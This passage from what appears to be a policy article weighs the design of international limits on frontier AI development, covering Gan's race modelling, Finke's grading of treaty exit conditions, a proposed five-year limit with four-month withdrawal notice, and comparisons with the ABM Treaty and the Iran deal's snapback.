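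Some domestic rules could increase the danger. Gan finds that a monthly ceiling on risk in the leading country raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 97% if the country behind it keeps racing. The ceiling slows the leader most when its models are already very capable, which gives the other country time to reach the same dangerous level.

### How a limit would end

A country that expected a freeze to end might be more willing to accept being second for a while. Finke compares the exit rules of earlier arms control and environmental treaties and finds that they mainly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave, and that none of the treaties specified when its purpose would count as achieved. He then grades several ways of loosening or ending a limit on AI.

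| Condition | Accuracy in tracking the risk | Ease of verification | Freedom left to states | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for ending | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No recorded cases of harm from AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| One worldwide project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
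| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Progress in safety and preparedness is the measure most closely tied to the risk, but governments would have to define it. They might require that testers be unable to make an AI system produce harmful output. Finke describes a system for which no tester succeeded on all ten test cases in 3,000 hours of testing. When its developers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. The rule would therefore have to specify who does the testing and for how long.

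Finke recommends a five-year limit during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for loosening it. If governments could not agree on these, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A country could also leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, and members would need time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to build one. The ABM Treaty required six months.

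Open withdrawal would be less dangerous than cheating. Under Gan's main assumptions, if a follower gave notice two years into a pause and kept to the limit until the notice expired, it would then need about five more months to catch up. The leader would have about nine months to prepare. But a five-year limit would last far longer than cooperation remains worthwhile in Gan's main example.

A known end date would let companies prepare in advance to race once the limit expired, much as critics of the Iran deal expected Iran to do with its centrifuges. Under Finke's plan, a country that wanted to restart could also reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. The Iran deal's snapback used the opposite default, since sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. If an AI limit likewise stayed in force until every member agreed to lift it, no country could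 end it by refusing to negotiate. But the United States could then keep the limit in place indefinitely, leaving China permanently in second place, which Salib expects China to refuse.
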